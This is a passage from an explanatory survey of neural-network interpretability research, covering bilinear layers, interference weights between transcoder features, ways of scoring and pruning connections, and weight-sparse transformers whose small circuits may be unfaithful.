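Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) simplify all the layers together in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. They first rewrite the layers from the pixels upwards, without changing the network's output, so that directions within a layer can be compared fairly. Then they work down from the output, calculate how much each direction contributes to the weights of the whole network, and remove those that contribute least. The computation grows in proportion to the number of layers but rises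 steeply with their width.

They tested this on a three-layer network that reads house numbers in photographs with about 85% accuracy. Removing about 70% of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy. Considering each layer separately would have missed most of this structure, because the connections into the first two bilinear layers effectively used 83 and 166 dimensions when measured that way, compared with 2.1 and 3.3 when the whole network was taken into account.

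The first two layers were also nearly linear. Each layer has a constant input of 1, and multiplying a value by 1 leaves it unchanged. Products with this constant made up about 90% of the norm of the interaction matrices in those layers. Dooms and colleagues therefore traced the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear. The resulting pictures showed clear digits.

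This last step is the linear combination method, with weighted sums carried down through several layers, but Dooms and colleagues had first measured how much of the weights the sum would ignore. The pictures are no longer exact, since the remaining 10% could matter for some images. The final squares are also essential, because a purely linear model reached only 23% accuracy on this task. Much of the gap is probably because house numbers can be light on dark or dark on light, and a squared match has the same value for both.

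The bilinear networks were slightly less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth, with 83.8% against 85.7% for one layer and 86.5% against 88.0% for four. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper networks to be harder to interpret if they rely on complex interactions across many layers.

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) calculate the similarity of two deep bilinear networks from their weights, without pictures. They work one layer at a time and don't need to build the full table of products. In one test, they trained a single-layer network on house numbers and then taught it to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9, which worked on 96% of the altered images. Comparing outputs on normal images showed little of the change, scoring 0.09 on a scale where a higher number means a sharper difference between the networks before and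 after. Comparing weights gave 0.24 for the whole network and 0.43 for the output for 9 alone.

The calculation showed that something had changed and which output it affected, but it did not produce an image of the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting changes than at finding the components responsible. They also applied the measure to a two-layer language model, but it works only for networks built from polynomial operations. Research of this kind is still rare. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these tables of products, discusses only three substantive works on interpretability.

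## Choosing connections by size or by effect

The eigenvalues of a bilinear layer limit how much truncation can lose. In other networks, keeping only the connections with the largest weights has no such limit, and relies on the assumption that those connections matter most. The assumption caused little trouble in Lee and colleagues' 2007 network, where most second-layer weights were tiny, but Voss and colleagues suspected that the long tail of small weights in InceptionV1 might matter. Since 2025, several groups have tested the assumption by removing connections from transformers and measuring the effect on the output. Most used language models, where a person can read the words at both ends of a connection and judge whether it makes sense.

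### Features that share dimensions

Transformer layers pass information along in a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. A feature, such as "wheel" or "Chinese text", is a direction in the vector's space, and the vector extends further in that direction when the feature is more strongly present.

A list of 256 numbers can have at most 256 perpendicular directions, but a network may need to represent thousands of features. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store the extra features in directions that overlap. This works if few features are active at once, because overlapping features then rarely interfere with each other.

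Superposition would explain why many units are polysemantic. A common remedy is to train a transcoder, a second network that imitates one of the transformer's MLP layers (the layers made of ordinary units with activation functions). The transcoder has many more units than the MLP layer, but only a few are active at a time, so each tends to represent a single feature. Each feature has an encoder vector, which measures how strongly the feature is present in the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the stream when it is active.

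The direct connection from a feature s to a later feature t is then a single number, the virtual weight:

virtual weight = (decoder vector of s) · (encoder vector of t)

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, multiply this number by the activation of s to get s's contribution to t on a particular input. Like an expanded weight in InceptionV1, a virtual weight is a product of weights along a path. The expanded weight leaves out the activation functions on its path, but this direct path has none.

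Virtual weights have a different problem, which is that they can connect unrelated features. Suppose a "wheel" feature writes along the direction (1, 0), and a later "bus" feature reads along the same direction. Their virtual weight is 1, as it should be. If a "fur" feature has to share the same two dimensions and reads along (0.6, 0.8), its virtual weight from "wheel" is 0.6, even though wheels have nothing to do with fur. This is called an interference weight. Finding better features does not remove it, because there are too few dimensions to keep all the features orthogonal.

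### A toy model with known answers

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the problem in a network small enough to know which connections are real. They present the results as preliminary. The network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(W'h + b)

Each feature is active 2% of the time. The virtual weights between inputs and outputs form the table W'W. Since the task is to return every feature unchanged, an ideal table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

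Twenty dimensions can't produce that table. If every feature has a direction of length 1, the squares of the table's 10,000 entries must add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. The diagonal accounts for 100, which leaves at least 400 for the other 9,900 entries, so their typical size is at least 0.2. On average, a feature's one real weight therefore holds at most a fifth of its total squared weight. The rule of keeping connections until they hold a chosen share of the squared weight works poorly here. If the 99 interference weights were equal in size, a target of 81% would keep the real weight and about 75 others.

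The network can work despite this interference because it only causes errors when features are active together, as a smaller case shows. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which makes every interference weight −0.5. When only the first feature is active, the outputs before the ReLU are (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the ReLU turns them into the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). When the first two are active together, the final outputs are (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0).

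Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. One compares each virtual weight with the value it would have if the features did not have to share dimensions. Under the other, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. They also trained the toy model twice from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights of the two networks were unrelated.

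A cutoff by size would still do well in this model, because the real weights stand out. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder model, in which 128 features share 16 dimensions and each output depends on a random selection of inputs. Only about 200 of its 16,384 virtual weights correspond to a connection in the task. Real and interference weights overlap in size, so every cutoff either drops real connections or keeps false ones. They believe the weights overlap in real language models too.

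### The largest weight from "IN"

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such weights in a trained transformer, as reported in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model has one layer, a residual stream of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its MLP layer and wrote out the virtual weights between tokens, positions in the text, features and outputs. The model's 2.9 million parameters expanded to about 331 million virtual weights because every pair had its own weight.

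One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model should predict "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" is to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes it worse. The model still does well because its other connections outweigh this one. Truncation with k = 1 would keep this weight and drop all the useful ones.

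#### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises on average when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The loss, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A rise of 0.01 nats means this probability typically falls by about 1%.

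For a weight w that leads directly to an output token,

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activity at the start of the connection and p is the probability the model gives to the token at the end. If the average were the same for every connection, ranking by effectiveness would be the same as ranking by size. It varies enormously because p does. The expression p(1 − p) is also the slope of a sigmoid with output p, so a connection to a token that the model has already ruled out is like a connection through a saturated unit.

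Removing the weight changes the loss on a single prediction by

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)))

plus sw if the token is the correct one. The table applies both formulas to three invented connections, with s = 1.

| Weight | Model's probability for the token | How often the token is correct | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 20% | never | 0.32 | −0.19 |
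| 4 | 0.01% | never | 0.0008 | −0.0001 |

The largest weight in the table has the smallest effect. It is also wrong, like the weight from "IN" to "utions", but it harms the model's predictions so little that there is hardly any training pressure to remove it. The other two weights have effects of equal size, although one helps the model and the other harms it.

In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible continuations in capital letters. The sizes of the weights did not separate the tokens this way. The median weight from "IN" was about a third the size of the largest, whereas the median effectiveness was one ten-thousandth of the highest.

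#### When the largest weights are useful

Choosing connections by size sometimes works. For one feature in the same model, which responds to Chinese text, sorting by effectiveness gives nearly the same list as sorting by size. The feature's largest weights point to the full stop used in East Asian writing and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European".

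Another feature responds mainly to word endings in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights point to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but some harmful weights stay among the helpful ones because effectiveness doesn't distinguish between them, as the first two rows of the table show.

A third feature is active almost only on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through the attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The two contributions nearly cancel, so the feature depends less on position than its largest inputs suggest. The most effective inputs include negative weights from spaces. Other code tokens excite the feature through attention, and these negative weights keep it off when the current token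 is a space. As with overlapping filters, the largest terms cancelled, and the viewer needed the others to understand the feature.

### How many connections matter

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 45% raised the loss by 0.00015 nats, removing 70% by about 0.01, and removing 85% by 0.07. For comparison, the full model's loss is about 5 nats lower than that of random guessing. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more at every stage. When only 1% of the virtual weights were kept, about as many as the model has parameters, the model performed badly even if the most effective ones were chosen.

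Most virtual weights are therefore unnecessary, but far too many remain for a person to read. Keeping 30% of them in a one-layer model leaves about 99 million.

Measuring helpfulness directly does not produce a short list of connections either. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% helped on average. This is consistent with the pruning result because most of these weights help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of all weights would hold 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% would hold 99%. The share of connections that matter therefore depends on how much of the model's performance the description has to explain, and even 2.4% is about 8 million weights. The estimates also add up the effects of weights tested one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

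Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would shorten the list much. They suspect that the model can be described more simply using other features, such as whole languages or parts of speech, so that a few connections would replace many separate ones between tokens.

Both scores need data, while the linear combination method does not. Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness from about 537 million tokens. They used a billion tokens to estimate the helpfulness of their sampled weights, because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and harms on others.

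### Removing ten concepts from a vision transformer

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) makes a similar comparison in image models. It uses cross-layer transcoders with 6,144 features per layer, and each feature can write to every later layer. The paper calls these features concepts and labels each one with the photographs that activate it most. The concepts range from colours and textures in the early layers to objects such as a school bus in the late ones.

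For a given class of image, Chen and colleagues ranked the earlier concepts by their virtual weights and fixed each of the top ten at its average activation. The more the model's accuracy falls, the more important those concepts were. They repeated this with three other rankings: a random one, one by co-activation (the share of cases in which both concepts are active), and one by the virtual weight multiplied by the co-activation. In the last ranking, a weight of 5 between concepts that are active together 1% of the time counts for 0.05, less than the 0.2 for a weight of 1 between concepts that are active together 20% of the time.

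The table shows the average accuracy over 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. CLIP learned from images paired with text, DINO from unlabelled images, and the supervised model from labelled photographs.

| | Nothing removed | Ten random concepts | Ten largest raw weights | Ten highest co-activations | Ten largest reweighted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
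| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Supervised | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Removing the concepts with the largest raw weights lowered CLIP's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.48, while removing those chosen after reweighting lowered it to 0.22. The raw weights carried some information, since removing concepts by raw weight did more damage than removing them at random in all three models. Neither size nor co-activation was enough by itself to find the most important concepts.

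The differences for DINO are less certain. Its result for raw weights is only 0.06 below its random result, and a change of that size may not mean much, since removing random concepts from CLIP raised its accuracy by 0.06. The advantage of reweighting is much larger than 0.06 in CLIP and the supervised model. All the selections contained ten concepts, so the experiment compares the rankings but does not show how many concepts a class needs.

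Reweighting also misses connections through which one feature reliably keeps another inactive. The two are never active together, so their connection gets a score of zero however strong it is. Turner and colleagues avoided this by calculating how active the later feature would have been without the connection.

A strong connection between concepts that rarely occur together can also reflect a real fault in the model, which someone who removed the connection as interference would miss. Chen and colleagues searched for concepts that had strong connections to a class but seldom appeared in a broader collection of its images. They found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier work had identified as misleading shortcuts.

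All of this depends on how closely the transcoders match the model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested this by replacing a vision transformer's MLP layers with transcoders. The model performed nearly as well as before when only late layers were replaced, but worse when every layer was replaced for all parts of the image. Virtual weights between early concepts therefore describe the original network less reliably than those between late concepts.

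### Reading only the outliers

Reading weights directly may still be worthwhile, at least for some features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues' method, WeightLens, describes the features of a language model's transcoder without a collection of texts. It keeps a connection only if its weight is an outlier for that feature. The threshold is 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the feature's average for connections to tokens, depending on the model, and 3 for connections to earlier features. A feature with no outliers gets no description, whereas truncation would always return a fixed number of connections, k.

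A threshold alone lets some noise through. If the weights followed a bell curve, about 0.13% would lie more than three standard deviations above the average, or about 22 of the connections to a layer of 16,000 features. WeightLens therefore finishes by running each candidate token through the model and keeping only those that activate the feature.

The method found valid descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of these features respond to particular tokens regardless of context, and their descriptions were at least as good as those from methods that search large datasets for strongly activating texts. The remaining features depend on context, which a direct connection from a token can't capture. The descriptions from large datasets were also poor for these features, so the failure isn't specific to methods that use weights.

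In their experiment on "IN", Turner and colleagues showed that the largest of a token's weights can be interference. WeightLens uses large weights only to pick candidates, which are then checked against the model's response. The same two steps would suit a picture made from a few strong filters, since a researcher can feed each filter to the network and check whether the unit responds.

### Learning the ranking

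Another option is to let training find the order in which to keep connections. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give every component of a model a score, which starts at zero. At each training step they draw a random k, switch the components with low scores mostly off, and adjust the scores to improve the model's output. The strength of each component is

sigmoid(score + c)

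where c is whatever number makes the strengths add up to k. With scores of 2, 0 and −1, for instance, the strengths are about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10 for k = 1, and 0.93, 0.65 and 0.41 for k = 2.

Because k changes throughout training, the method produces a single ranking for all values of k. The ten best components are always among the twenty best, which is why the method is named after nested dolls. A viewer can see how quickly the output improves with more components and then decide how many to keep. Erhan and colleagues had no systematic way to choose that number.

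Arora and colleagues tried this on a version of the harder 128-feature toy model that kept the compression into 16 dimensions fixed during training. They also ranked the weights by size, by co-activation, and by two scores that multiply each weight by a measure of how active its ends are. The learned ranking did much better than all four. A method based on averaged gradients was best at finding the weights that belonged to the task, but the learned ranking gave the lowest loss as k varied.

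Removing some of the weights lowered the network's loss, because the ranking had put harmful interference last. Such a ranking is useful for finding what a network does well. But the complete network still has the harmful weights, so a description that leaves them out would not predict all of its mistakes.

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* chooses connections earlier, while training the transcoder. A mask over each table of virtual weights switches each connection on or off, and training penalises the number left on. Each feature then depends on only a few features in earlier layers.

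### Networks trained with few connections

If a network has few connections, a viewer can show them all. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models of this kind on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer entries as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

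This is truncation by size, but the network keeps learning after each cut, so the remaining weights can compensate for the removed ones. The finished network's list of connections is complete, because the weights that Gao and colleagues removed are zero in that network.

Across 20 simple tasks, the smallest circuits found in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those found in an ordinary model, at equal overall performance. A circuit here is a set of units and connections that can do the task while everything else stays fixed at its average value.

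The clearest example is a circuit of nine connections that determines whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the text. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough to inspect without knowing the task in advance. A circuit for counting nested brackets was much less tidy, with 283 connections around its six main channels and more than a thousand around the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their account. They still used their explanation of this circuit to predict correctly that a very long list would make the model lose count, because the model averages over the text so far.

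The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect the approach to reach the most capable models.

Deleting weights from a finished network does not have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined a vision transformer after pruning. Removing 70% of the weights left the circuits for individual classes with about 3 times fewer weights, and removing 90% left them with about 9 times fewer, but the network as a whole shrank by roughly the same factors. The circuits did not take up a smaller share of the surviving weights, and they involved slightly more of the network's units and other components than before.

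#### Small circuits that mislead

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment on three tasks with English text. As expected, the sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked easy to interpret. Drori then asked whether the circuits showed what the complete model was doing.

One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence beginning with a man's name and "when" after one beginning with a woman's name. The model had no reason to have learned this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes (units and other components) that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. A search through enough combinations can therefore assemble a circuit that does a task the model never learned.

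Some nodes also changed their meaning. One node did not distinguish questions from statements in the complete model, but it did in a circuit, because removing the other nodes had changed its inputs.

A further test used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori selected circuits using only sentences that paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The complete model gave the correct word an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on this method. Many of the circuits did rely on it, and they gave the correct word almost no probability on such sentences. Whether the search found one of these circuits depended on its random starting point.

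Drori blames the search for small circuits and does not conclude that sparse training itself is at fault. The same concern applies to any method that chooses connections by how well the remaining ones perform, including learned rankings. Scoring connections inside the complete network, as Turner and colleagues do, makes this problem less likely because it doesn't involve searching for a combination that happens to work.

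The smallest selection may not be the best either. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their averages. Drori later thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" would have needed about 100 more nodes.
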